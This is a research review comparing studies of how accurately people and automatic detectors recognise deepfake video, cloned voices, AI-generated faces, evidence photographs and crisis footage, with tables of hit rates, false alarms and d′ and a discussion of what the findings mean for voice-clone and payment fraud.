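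These figures are rough because they average over many people and speeches. Still, people did better than they could have with two independent sources of evidence, even though the calculation for Experiment 3 counts the words twice, once as speech and once as subtitles. The most likely reason is that video with sound also shows whether the voice and the face match, which neither channel can show alone. This explanation fits Cooke and colleagues' finding that sound helped people judge the same video clips.

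*What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested how well 80 people with different levels of hearing could detect clips made with several voice-cloning, lip-syncing and face-swapping methods. When only the sound was fake, hearing participants caught 90.3% of the clips. Deaf participants without cochlear implants caught 41.2%, and they called genuine clips fake about as often. When both sound and picture were fake, every group caught between 84% and 87%. Participants who couldn't hear flaws in the sound could still find them in the picture.

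A forger who knows that a target can't hear well can neglect the voice and concentrate on the lip movements. One who can't make a convincing video can send a voice message or an email instead, so extra channels protect people only when they can insist on them.

The advantage also lasts only as long as generators leave flaws people can notice. Müller and Choong (2026) found that listeners correctly judged about 61% to 66% of clips from commercial speech generators and generators built on language models, compared with 75% to 77% for some older designs. Wav2Lip altered the mouth in an existing video, so the mouth might not match the rest of the picture. Current video generators can produce the picture and sound together, so the video may have no join between real and altered material.

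Few people have voices as familiar as Biden's and Trump's, and participants could compare each clip with years of television. The website visitors, most of them outside the United States, scored seven points lower on sound than the recruited Americans, which may partly reflect less familiarity with the voices. An employee who has spoken to the finance director twice has far less to compare a voice with. The employee might do better with a parent or a spouse than with a president, but these experiments didn't test that.

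### Spotting a fake and believing it

Groh and colleagues' results seem to contradict the realism heuristic, a rule of thumb that the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described in 2008. It holds that people trust video more than text because video looks more like the real world. If so, fabricated video should fool more people than the same fabrication in writing, at least if the video has no obvious flaws.

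Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021), in *Seeing Is Believing*, gave 180 people in India one of three false news stories as text, sound or video. On a seven-point scale, the stories scored 4.58 for credibility as video, 3.94 as sound and 3.87 as text. The difference came from people who cared little about the topic. The videos used misleading or crudely edited footage, not AI-generated faces or voices. One showed plastic going into a machine and supposedly coming out as rice. Viewers could doubt the story, but there was no poor lip-syncing to show that it was fake.

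Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that politicians who dismiss a real scandal as fake are less believable when the evidence against them is a video than when it is a written report.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) measured belief and persuasion separately in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. Their two studies had 7,609 American respondents and used messages drawn from 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, a respondent watched the video, read a detailed transcript, or saw nothing. Compared with the transcript, video raised people's belief that the events had really happened by 0.26 and 0.28 standard deviations in the two studies, which would move a person from the median to about the 60th percentile. It moved their opinions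 on the issue by only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, to about the 53rd or 54th percentile.

This doesn't contradict Groh and colleagues. Wittenberg and colleagues did not ask people to tell deepfakes from real clips, so their results can't show whether video makes fakes easier to catch, and Groh and colleagues didn't measure changes of opinion. Both teams found that people more readily accept that genuine events happened when they see them on video. For fraud, belief matters more than persuasion, because an employee who believes that the manager asked for a payment may make it without changing their mind about anything else.

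*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) is harder to reconcile with Groh and colleagues' findings because it did test fabricated material. In late 2020, the researchers placed an invented scandal about the politician Elizabeth Warren in a simulated news feed. They made the deepfake with industry partners and a professional actor. The video deceived 42% of people, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). The video also made people only slightly more hostile to Warren than the other versions did, and the difference was not significant.

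Video may make an event feel more real but also expose the forger's mistakes, and these two effects may have cancelled out here. Both effects make genuine footage more believable, but they oppose each other in a deepfake, and the balance depends on how good the fake is and how closely people look. This would explain why video fooled more people in India, where the footage had no synthetic flaws, and fewer in Groh and colleagues' experiments, where people were looking for such flaws. This is still a conjecture, because Barari and colleagues' comparison used a single scandal and did not separate the two effects.

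How closely people look seems to matter. Barari and colleagues also asked the same respondents to pick out deepfakes from a feed of eight videos, and even the politically knowledgeable were right only about 60% of the time. In 2023, Groh and colleagues reused 12 videos from that research, and their participants correctly identified 83% of the deepfakes and 85% of the real clips. They had to watch for at least 15 seconds before answering, but more people had also seen deepfakes by then.

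The findings still conflict on people who aren't looking for fakes. In Experiment 5, these participants voiced far more suspicion of fabricated videos than of fabricated transcripts, whereas Barari and colleagues found no such effect of video in their news feed. But Groh and colleagues made everyone spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters about it, which is much more attention than most people give a post. Showing the same deepfakes with and without that minimum time would show whether casual viewers miss the flaws or notice them and believe the video anyway.

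## Cloned voices

A fraudster on the phone is more likely to imitate a daughter or a finance director than a president, and the person who answers has no video to check the voice against. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, studied clones of ordinary people's voices. They used recordings of 220 Americans who had answered 32 prompts, some by reading a set sentence aloud and some in their own words. They cloned each speaker's voice from the first two answers, using Instant Voice Cloning, an ElevenLabs service that cost as little as $5 a month, and had the clone repeat what the speaker had said. The clips averaged about five seconds.

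### Who is speaking, and whether it is a person

The team split 604 listeners between two tasks. In the identity task, 304 people heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't know that some of the voices were synthetic. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83.3% of the time. The median was 11.1% for two different people whose voices a speaker-recognition program had rated as similar, so listeners weren't simply saying "same" to everything.

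The clones fell short of the originals. While 58.6% of listeners accepted every genuine pair as the same speaker, only 26.6% accepted every pair that combined a clone with its original. But each clone sounded consistent from clip to clip. The median listener matched two clips of the same clone every time, so a fraudster who uses one clone for two calls will sound like the same caller.

In the naturalness task, another 300 people heard one clip at a time, half of them clones, and decided whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the genuine clips and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a hit rate of 60.8% and a false-alarm rate of 32.6%:

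d′ = z(0.608) − z(0.326) ≈ 0.274 + 0.451 ≈ 0.73

The listeners' response bias, c, is about 0.09, so they leaned only slightly towards "real". They had some skill, about as much as the invented viewers in the first section, whose d′ was 0.78.

The identity result matters more for fraud than the naturalness result. People who answer the phone want to know who is calling and seldom wonder whether the caller is a machine. The naturalness task alerted listeners to that possibility and played them examples of AI voices beforehand. The identity task gave no such hint, which makes it closer to an ordinary call. If Levine is right that people start to doubt only when something prompts them, a listener who recognizes the boss's voice has no reason to ask whether it is AI-generated, and may never use the detection ability measured by the d′ of 0.73.

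The identity task was still easier than recognizing a caller on the phone, because listeners heard the genuine voice a moment before or after the clone, while an employee has to compare the caller's voice with a memory.

### Longer clips and unscripted speech

People judged naturalness more accurately when clips were longer, but in the identity task they also answered "same" more often. The analysis combined genuine pairs with pairs that included a clone, so it doesn't show that longer clips made clones more convincing. Still, the results suggest that a long conversation could help a suspicious listener detect a clone while reassuring a listener who suspects nothing.

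Scripted speech favored the clones in both tasks, according to Barrington and colleagues. Listeners were worse at judging the naturalness of sentences that the speaker had read aloud, and more often thought the same person was speaking. The paper's regression tables label both effects the other way round, apparently by mistake. The results of a follow-up with 30 new listeners and 25 new clips match the text. Median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones, and 83.3% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The researchers wanted to separate the effect of the script from that of length, but the unscripted clips still tended to be longer, and neither script nor length had a significant effect once the analysis included both.

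Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The six clips that every listener in the naturalness task judged correctly were all genuine. Five were unscripted, and the six contained mouth clicks, background noise and plenty of "um" and "ah". Spontaneous speech may mainly help people recognize a real person, which is little use when the caller is a clone. A fraudster can also use voice conversion, where someone talks and software changes the voice, so the hesitations are real. Open-ended questions are still worth asking, because the caller has to know the answers.

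When listeners described their methods, they most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise. Noise had no significant effect on accuracy. The least accurate fifth of listeners relied on breathing as much as on inflection, while the most accurate fifth focused more on the pace of speech.

### Why other tests give different scores

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) also used Instant Voice Cloning, in October 2024, but their listeners were much worse at telling clones from real voices. Fifty people in the United Kingdom heard 40 human voices and 40 clones read short sentences. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. Average d′ was 0.10, not significantly different from guessing. In a second experiment, 50 new listeners judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human,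 with a d′ of 0.13.

Before 2025, most tests found that listeners did better than this. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested listeners on one English and one Mandarin speaker, and Barrington and colleagues put the accuracy at 70%. They also cite 73% for a 2024 test by Warren and colleagues and 80% for a 2021 listening game. Müller and Choong, who later repeated the game, give its figure as 72.8%. None of these tests used the best commercial generators of their time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews the wider literature and finds that many studies report accuracy between 60% and 80%. It also lists an average of 42% among one group of university students and 16% for recordings that mix genuine and fake speech.

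Accuracy averaged across real and fake clips was about 73% in the 2021 game, 64% in Barrington and colleagues' test and 52% in the first experiment by Lavan and colleagues. The drop from 64% to 52% probably has a cause other than improved clones. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and other noises from all their recordings, and chose human clips without stutters or hesitations. Those sounds had made the six easiest clips in Barrington and colleagues' test easy. Lavan and colleagues also used only scripted sentences and made their clones from about four minutes of speech, whereas Barrington and colleagues had used two answers.

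Müller and Choong's 2026 data support this reading. Their listeners had a d′ of about 0.65 against fakes from commercial generators alone, close to the 0.73 in Barrington and colleagues' study, which used clips from far fewer generators. Listeners do seem to be much less accurate against commercial generators than against older ones. Lavan and colleagues' result shows that little accuracy remains when the speech contains no coughs or stumbles.

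The title of their paper refers to "hyperrealism", an effect researchers had found in AI-generated faces, which people called human more often than they did photographs of real humans. On average, the cloned voices didn't show this effect. A few clones scored as more real than the person they copied, but each comparison is based on a single short clip.

Lavan and colleagues also tested ElevenLabs voices that weren't modelled on a particular person, like those that narrate advertisements and online videos. Listeners judged 41% of these to be human, compared with 81% of real voices (d′ = 1.30). People who have learned what AI sounds like from such narration may expect a clone of a relative's voice to sound the same, and feel reassured when the caller doesn't.

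The 40 human recordings that scored 81% were the same ones that scored 62% beside the clones. When the researchers mixed all three kinds of voice, the human recordings scored 72%. So real voices can score almost 20 points lower because the voices presented with them are more convincing. This could explain some of the growing distrust of real speech that Müller and Choong report.

People may also notice differences between real and synthetic speech without recognising which is synthetic. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of recordings they suspected were synthetic. The listeners detected wholly synthetic speech at rates below chance, yet they rated qualities such as expressiveness and clarity differently for real and synthetic speech. Changing the instructions, the listeners' mood or the label on a recording had no overall effect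 on accuracy. Practice with feedback helped a little in Müller and Choong's game, where accuracy was 67% in people's first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, though some of that gain may come from poor players giving up.

### Language and accent

Mai and colleagues found that English and Mandarin speakers did about equally well at detecting fake speech in their own language. Nautilus reported that the fakes fooled both groups about 27% of the time. Mai told the magazine that a language would be harder to imitate only if the generator lacked training data for it.

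Not knowing the language seems to make detection harder. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played ElevenLabs clones and genuine recordings to 28 native Spanish speakers, nearly all of whom knew no Japanese. Accuracy was 65.8% in Spanish and 55.2% in Japanese. This is compatible with Mai's results, because a generator may imitate two languages equally well while a listener can judge only one of them.

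Speaking style mattered too, as Barrington and colleagues had found. The Spanish listeners scored 57.5% on Spanish audiobooks and 74.5% on Spanish interviews. They always heard the audiobooks first, so practice may have helped, but the gain for Japanese was only five points. People apparently need to understand a conversation to tell that its pauses and hesitations are wrong.

In Lavan and colleagues' study, a British accent increased British listeners' trust more than their ability to spot synthetic voices. They were more likely to call a voice human if it had a British accent, and this didn't depend in any systematic way on whether the voice was real or synthetic. In 2026, Müller and Choong found no significant advantage for native English speakers, but the non-native speakers in their study had chosen to play an English listening game, so they probably knew the language well.

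### The same person on another day

A newer test of identity judgments seems to contradict the 83.3% figure. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. The clones came from Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial speech generator. When listeners compared a genuine recording with a clone of the same speaker, they answered "different" 41% of the time.

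The comparison with genuine recordings makes that figure less surprising.

| Share of "same" answers | ElevenLabs clones, 2025 (median listener) | Cartesia clones, 2026 (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, clips from one recording or set of recordings | 100% | 91% |
| One person, recordings from different occasions | not tested | 69% |
| A person and their clone | 83.3% | 59% |
| Two different people | 11.1% | 26% |

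Tang and Groh paired genuine recordings of the same person from separate interviews and podcasts. People sound different when they are tired, excited or using another microphone, and listeners rejected 31% of these pairs even though both recordings were real. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their answers for one online task, probably in one sitting, so their listeners did not have to allow for changes in a voice between sessions.

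Tang and Groh also made each clone from the same recording used in the matching genuine pair, so the clone could reproduce anything unusual about the speaker's voice that day. Listeners rejected the real recording 31% of the time and its clone 41% of the time, so cloning accounts for only about ten points of the 41%.

Given the 2026 result, the 83.3% probably overstates how often people would accept a clone of someone they had heard once, on another occasion. But taking the 41% as the rate at which clones fail would be a bigger mistake, because the real speaker fails nearly as often. The two figures are also hard to compare directly, because they come from different generators and a median across listeners can differ from an average across answers.

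Cloning a voice helps a fraudster less if an ordinary voice would have fooled the listener anyway. In Tang and Groh's test, a different person of the same gender, age group and accent group passed as the speaker 26% of the time, while a clone passed 59% of the time. The difference was far larger in Barrington and colleagues' test.

Some clones are also much better than others. Most listeners answered "different" for 26% of the clone pairs, compared with 17% of the genuine pairs from different occasions, though each clone pair received only about ten judgments. A fraudster needs just one good clone and can discard the rest. López-Jareño and colleagues similarly generated at least three versions of every voice and kept the one that researchers or native speakers preferred.

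### Voices that listeners know well

These experiments mostly measure how people hear voices they don't know. Tang and Groh used public figures, but listeners failed to name the first speaker in 78% of judgments. A mother hearing her son has years of phone calls to draw on. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh shows that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two different people. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) also found brain responses suggesting that people represent personally familiar voices in finer detail.

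That knowledge may help a mother notice that the caller stresses a word in a way her son never does. But she has also learned to recognize his voice despite colds, hangovers and bad reception, so she may accept a clone that sounds slightly off.

Only a few experiments bear on this, and one reported test is best ignored. An article by TechDator (2026) says people failed to detect cloned voices of friends, relatives and colleagues, and attributes the test to the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The article gives neither the paper's title nor the number of listeners, and no paper matching the description has been found.

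Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, cloned the voices of people who knew each other. They had 47 of them rate recordings and clones of themselves and their friend, and had 47 strangers rate the same voices. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the speaker rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same. The researchers suspect that generators smooth out accents and speaking styles, which would please strangers but remove some of what friends listen for. The results show that friends hear a difference, but participants didn't have to say which voices were fake, so we can't tell whether they would hang up on a clone.

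Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*. They gave an animated character the cloned voice of an online creator and played it to 65 people who followed that creator. Many of those who commented on the likeness recognized the voice but pointed out where it differed from the original. The clones came from XTTSv2, an openly available generator, and the character's stiff face also gave viewers a reason to be suspicious.

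Knowing a celebrity's voice seems to help less. In López-Jareño and colleagues' experiment, listeners correctly judged 76.7% of the clips when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with 28 listeners, the experiment could only have reliably detected a large difference. CREST's *Synthetic Celebs, Fabricated Family* suggests that experience of a celebrity may even hinder listeners, because people judged the recordings partly by their opinions about the speaker.

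*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the closest experiment to a real scam, and also the smallest. Researchers staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a clone of one person's voice and making the call appear to come from that person's number. They found the combination highly persuasive, though the familiar number may have contributed as much as the familiar voice. The participants could think of no immediate defense except agreeing on a code word in advance.

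Friends and relatives are probably better than strangers at detecting a clone when they listen closely. It is unknown how much of this advantage remains during a frightening phone call, since nobody appears to have run a large detection test with current clones of listeners' own friends and families.

### Bad lines and good excuses

A phone call removes some of the sound that listeners use to tell voices apart. In *Effects of the telephone on perceived voice similarity*, Nolan, McDougall and Hudson recorded 15 young men with similar accents simultaneously in studio and telephone quality. Listeners rated the same pairs of voices as more alike over the telephone, which should make impersonation easier. Voices sounded less alike when one clip was studio quality and the other telephone quality. Someone who knows a colleague mainly from the office must therefore expect them to sound a little wrong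 on the phone, and can't treat every oddity as suspicious.

Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, tested how degraded audio affects naturalness judgments, using three speech generators from 2019. In clean audio, listeners took the two weaker generators for human about 20% of the time. Background restaurant noise raised this to about 45%, and a simulated poor mobile connection had a similar effect. The strongest generator, a version of Tacotron 2, gained less because listeners already took it for human about 80% of the time in clean audio, as often as they did real people. Today's clones probably resemble that generator more than the other two. A poor connection may therefore make little difference to the best clones but help a fraudster deceive people with a weaker one.

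Some interference makes people more suspicious. When Terblanche and colleagues simulated an internet call with missing fragments of sound, listeners rated all voices, including the real ones, as less human. Perhaps the gaps sounded like what people expect from a computer.

Noise can also mask a clone's flaws while leaving its words understandable. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* reports an experiment in which listeners heard voices over static and understood 67.5% of the words spoken by clones, compared with 54.1% of those spoken by the human originals. Adank, one of the researchers, told AIP that she had expected the opposite.

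The caller can then supply an explanation for anything that still sounds wrong. Sharon Brightwell lost $15,000 in July 2025 to a caller she believed was her daughter, crying after a car accident, according to Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. Few people know exactly how their daughter sounds in that state, so an odd pitch or rhythm fits the story. No experiment cited here tested whether people excuse a clone's flaws as distress. But Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners rated synthetic speech differently without marking it as fake, and a story that explains the difference would presumably make them even less likely to call it fake.

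A listener on a phone call also can't see the speaker's face, so they can't check whether the lips match the words, as viewers could in Groh and colleagues' experiments.

Phone lines also make cloned voices harder for software to detect. Müller and Choong's automatic detector was right 94.5% of the time, but their clips hadn't passed through a telephone network. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) notes that detectors trained on clean audio lose accuracy on phone calls and compressed messages. Of the 36 voice measurements it compares, only four separated real from fake speech by a wide margin, and all four concern the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. A model that used those four gave steady results across seven kinds of line and compression, but it wasn't accurate enough to work as a detector by itself.

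## Generated faces, photographs and video clips

Someone who receives a photograph can enlarge it, return to it later or show it to a colleague, which they cannot do during a phone call. Generated faces were still among the hardest fakes to detect in the early surveys, and in some experiments people judged them real more often than they did actual photographs.

### Faces that look more real than photographs

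Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested whether people could tell real faces from faces made by StyleGAN2, the generator that Frank and colleagues also used. Participants answered correctly about 48% of the time. A second group, who received training and feedback, reached only 59%.

Miller and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed these results and ran a new experiment with White faces only. People judged 66% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51% of the photographs. That gives a hit rate of 34%, a false-alarm rate of 49% and a d′ of about −0.4. The negative d′ means people noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

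The likely explanation is that typical faces feel familiar, and viewers take that familiarity as a sign that the person exists. Psychologists often describe a "face space", in which each face has a position according to its features and the average face lies in the middle. Most faces are fairly close to the middle, while one with a very long chin or wide-set eyes is further out. A face near the middle resembles many others that a viewer has seen, so it feels familiar even at first sight.

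StyleGAN2 generates faces after learning from a large set of photographs which combinations of features are common, and it reproduces common combinations more reliably than rare ones. It also has a setting that reduces visible flaws by pulling every face towards the average. When Miller and colleagues had people rate generated and real faces, the generated ones seemed more average, more familiar and less memorable. Viewers who expect generated faces to look odd will therefore suspect real faces with unusual features, such as uneven ears. The effect appeared only for White faces, probably because most of the people in the training photographs were White.

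Hyperrealism mainly helps someone inventing a person, such as for a fake profile. A forger who wants a picture of a particular finance director has to reproduce that director's face, however unusual it is.

### Faces, scenes and documents from newer generators

Newer generators can make a whole scene from a written description, but their faces don't always have the same advantage. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online game that 12,500 people played during one week of August 2024. The game used about 350 real photographs and 700 images from generators such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3, plus faces from generative adversarial networks, the older family of generators that includes StyleGAN2. Players were right 62% of the time, but about two-thirds of the images they saw were fake, so a player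 who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 68%.

Players did best on people (65%) and worst on landscapes (59%), according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images from Real* (2025). Cooke and colleagues had found the reverse, which they attributed to people taking in a face as a whole. Roca and colleagues suggest instead that people recognize faces so well that they notice when one looks wrong. The choice of generators is a better explanation than either, though both are plausible. In Roca and colleagues' own game, players caught fewer than half of the faces from the older networks, even though people were the easiest subject overall. Many of the other portraits had the polished studio look of Midjourney or DALL-E, which players had probably learned to recognize.

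Players also caught fewer than half of the "inpainted" images, in which AI replaces one object in a real photograph. Nearly everything in such a picture is genuine, so players have little to notice. A fraudster who alters one detail of a genuine photograph would have the same advantage.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, set a harder test with Midjourney v7. Pavão used descriptions of real photographs of men and women as prompts, chose settings that reduce Midjourney's usual gloss, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The 165 users correctly identified 55.8% of the photographs and 51.8% of the fakes. Midjourney's images had been among the easier ones to identify in Roca and colleagues' game, so people seem to have recognized them mostly by a style that users can turn down.

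Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI* (2025) reports that people did much better in research led by Groh, judging about five in six images correctly. Pavão deliberately selected convincing fakes, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

Photographs that support a claim for money are closer to the employee's problem than portraits are. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs like those people submit in disputes, such as pictures of cracked screens, spoiled food, dented cars and receipts. An AI model described each photograph, and six generators each made a new image from the description. The team did not select the best results. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated images. They were right 64.8% of the time, catching 65.4% of the fakes and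 wrongly flagging 35.8% of the real photographs.

The last column of the table shows the average for four AI models that can interpret images: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL.

| Generator | Share of fakes that people caught | Share that the AI models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
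| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

People distinguish Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures from real photographs poorly but better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.33. Tan and colleagues describe people's results on the two strongest generators as no better than chance, but those results are hit rates, which should be compared with the 35.8% of real photographs that people flagged as generated, rather than with 50%.

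The subject of a photograph affected how readily people called it fake more than how well they could tell real from fake. They wrongly flagged 51.3% of real receipts but missed only 29.1% of the fake ones. For damaged electronics, they wrongly flagged 31.2% and missed 43.1%. Sensitivity (d′) was similar, at about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics, while response bias (c) moved from −0.29 (leaning towards "fake") to 0.16 (leaning towards "real"). Perhaps people remember that older generators garbled text and so distrust any picture full of small print. Accuracy was lowest for receipts (60.8%), though the test included only 20 real ones.

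The evidence conflicts on whether looking for longer helps people spot fakes. In Pavão's test, answers that took more time were more often right. In Tan and colleagues' study, accuracy fell from 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, to 60.6% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. When people choose how long to look, they spend longest on the images they find difficult, so slow answers can be less accurate because the images are harder. Josephs and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the clip length themselves, and found that two-second clips made people worse at spotting face swaps. Looking for at least a few seconds therefore seems to help, but nobody has shown that looking for a second minute improves accuracy.

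### Video clips

How easily people detect a generated video depends partly on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities*, first presented in December 2025, viewers detected 79% of clips that animated a still image, but fewer than half of those generated from text or "outpainted" (extended beyond the frame of a real video). They correctly identified 64% of the real footage.

These differences can't be attributed to the techniques, because the text-to-video clips came from Google's Veo 3 while the others came mainly from different generators, and each technique supplied only six clips. The results also varied with the subject. Viewers detected outpainted nature scenes 61% of the time but outpainted historical scenes only 32% of the time, and each figure comes from two clips.

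Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, provide better evidence that animating a still image doesn't make a video easy to spot. They took the opening frame from each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and had nine generators continue the scene from that frame and a written prompt. A forger could do the same with a news photograph. Twenty reviewers then labeled the clips "real", "generated" or "uncertain".

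The reviewers were correct in 60.3% of their judgments on generated clips and 71.9% of those on real footage. They mistook real footage for generated in 22.8% of judgments and were uncertain in the rest. They caught 75.8% of the clips from OmniWeaving, the generator easiest to detect, but only 45.1% of those from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. All of these clips began from a still image, so the 79% in *Synthetic Realities* doesn't apply to the technique in general. On average, the reviewers caught 68.6% of clips from the four open-source generators and 52.9% from the five closed ones.

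Ordinary viewers would probably do worse. Each of the almost 18,000 videos received three judgments, or roughly 2,700 per reviewer, so the reviewers had a lot of practice. In addition, about nine in ten of the videos were fake, and Josephs and colleagues found that people catch more face swaps when fakes are common.

About one generated clip in 25, or 633 in total, fooled all five reviewers who saw it. Half of these came from Kling and Seedance 2.0. Someone who can generate a few dozen versions and keep the best doesn't need a generator that is convincing on average.

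*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test using everyday subjects. In November 2025, 973 American adults watched silent clips of scenes such as cooking and melting glaciers, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether clips were real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time, with almost no bias towards either answer.

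### People and automatic detectors

In early 2025, an American judge asked a team at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. The researchers replaced his face with those of two volunteers, and the detection software they tried failed to recognize the results as fake. They suspected that the moving camera and the small, often hidden face caused the failure, since most detectors are trained on examples of well-lit people facing the camera.

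*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. Half of the people judged clips based on YouTube footage, including fakes made with ten forgery techniques. The other half judged videos that volunteers had recorded at home, often on phones, and face swaps that the research team had made from those videos with publicly available tools.

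| Accuracy | YouTube footage | Home recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Several people combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| All detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

The average detector is a weak standard of comparison, because a company would buy the best one it could find. The team trained 32 designs on each of three collections of deepfakes, two of them several years old, and kept 95 of the resulting 96 versions. Combining them all, with more weight for the more accurate ones, gave 86.9% on the YouTube footage, well above the average person. But even the combination did badly on the home recordings, so the choice of detector can't be the whole explanation.

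People and detectors made different mistakes. When the combined human judgment was confidently wrong, it had usually mistaken a fake for a real video, while the detectors' few confident errors were all real videos flagged as fake. No video caused a confident error in both groups. This is why adding detectors helped with the YouTube footage, but it did nothing for the home recordings, where the detectors had little to contribute.

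Combining people's answers doesn't always help. Soprano and colleagues collected ten judgments on each video and found that a majority vote didn't catch the manipulations that most workers had missed. In Postiglione and colleagues' test, a typical video received about six judgments, and different people evidently missed different fakes.

Software can easily beat people at detecting fakes on familiar material. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, cite accuracy of 87.5% to 97.5% for detectors on clips from FakeAVCeleb, a 2021 collection on which people scored 63.3%. Roca and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy for their own image detector, against 62% for the players. But detectors can do much worse on new generators, as Liang and colleagues found when they tested seven of them. They measured how often each detector gave a fake a more suspicious score than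 a real clip, where 50% is guessing. The detectors had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public collections, but on the crisis footage they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator.

Sharing a video makes it even harder for software to detect fakes. Liang and colleagues simulated social media sharing by recompressing clips, halving their resolution, lowering the frame rate and adding a news badge. Detectors built on multimodal AI models caught an average of 46.0% of the original fakes, but only 1.4% after all these changes. The badge contributed to the drop even though it didn't alter the scene. Sharing also makes generated still images harder to detect. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected 85% of generated images in their original form, 71% after transmission and 62% after re-digitization, which means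 turning a displayed or printed picture back into a file.

The general-purpose AI models in Tan and colleagues' study flagged none of the real photographs but missed most fakes from the best generators, so their "real" verdicts are very weak evidence. Their "fake" verdicts deserve to be taken seriously, but a test on 200 real photographs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Gemini 3 Flash caught 14% of the fakes from the strongest generator. If a model caught fakes at that rate, had a 1.5% false-alarm rate, and checked photographs of which one in 100 were fake, about 91% of the images it flagged would be real.

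Postiglione and colleagues' results suggest that software can catch the fakes that deceive people, and Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) report in *BabelFake* that the fakes people find most realistic aren't necessarily the hardest for detectors. Liang and colleagues, however, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on the 633 clips that had fooled all five reviewers. When each clip was paired with its real counterpart, the model was right about 55% of the time, compared with 61% on a matched sample of all the clips. *BabelFake* also reports that detectors did much worse when a fake picture came with its original sound, which a forger could exploit. Cooke and colleagues found that people also had trouble with that combination.

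### Why the figures differ so much

The next table gives the main results in the same measures. It includes *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), an early test of varied AI images, for historical context. The figures for Tan and colleagues and for Liang and colleagues leave out "unsure" and "uncertain" answers.

| Test | Fakes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* | Varied images, 2023 | 56% | 33% | 0.58 |
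| Roca and colleagues | Varied images, 2024 | 63% | about 40% | about 0.6 |
| Pavão | Selected images of people, 2025 | 52% | 44% | 0.19 |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photographs, 2026 | 65% | 36% | 0.76 |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Silent video, 2025 | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Xue and colleagues | Silent video, 2025 | 62% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis video, 2026 | 64% | 24% | 1.06 |

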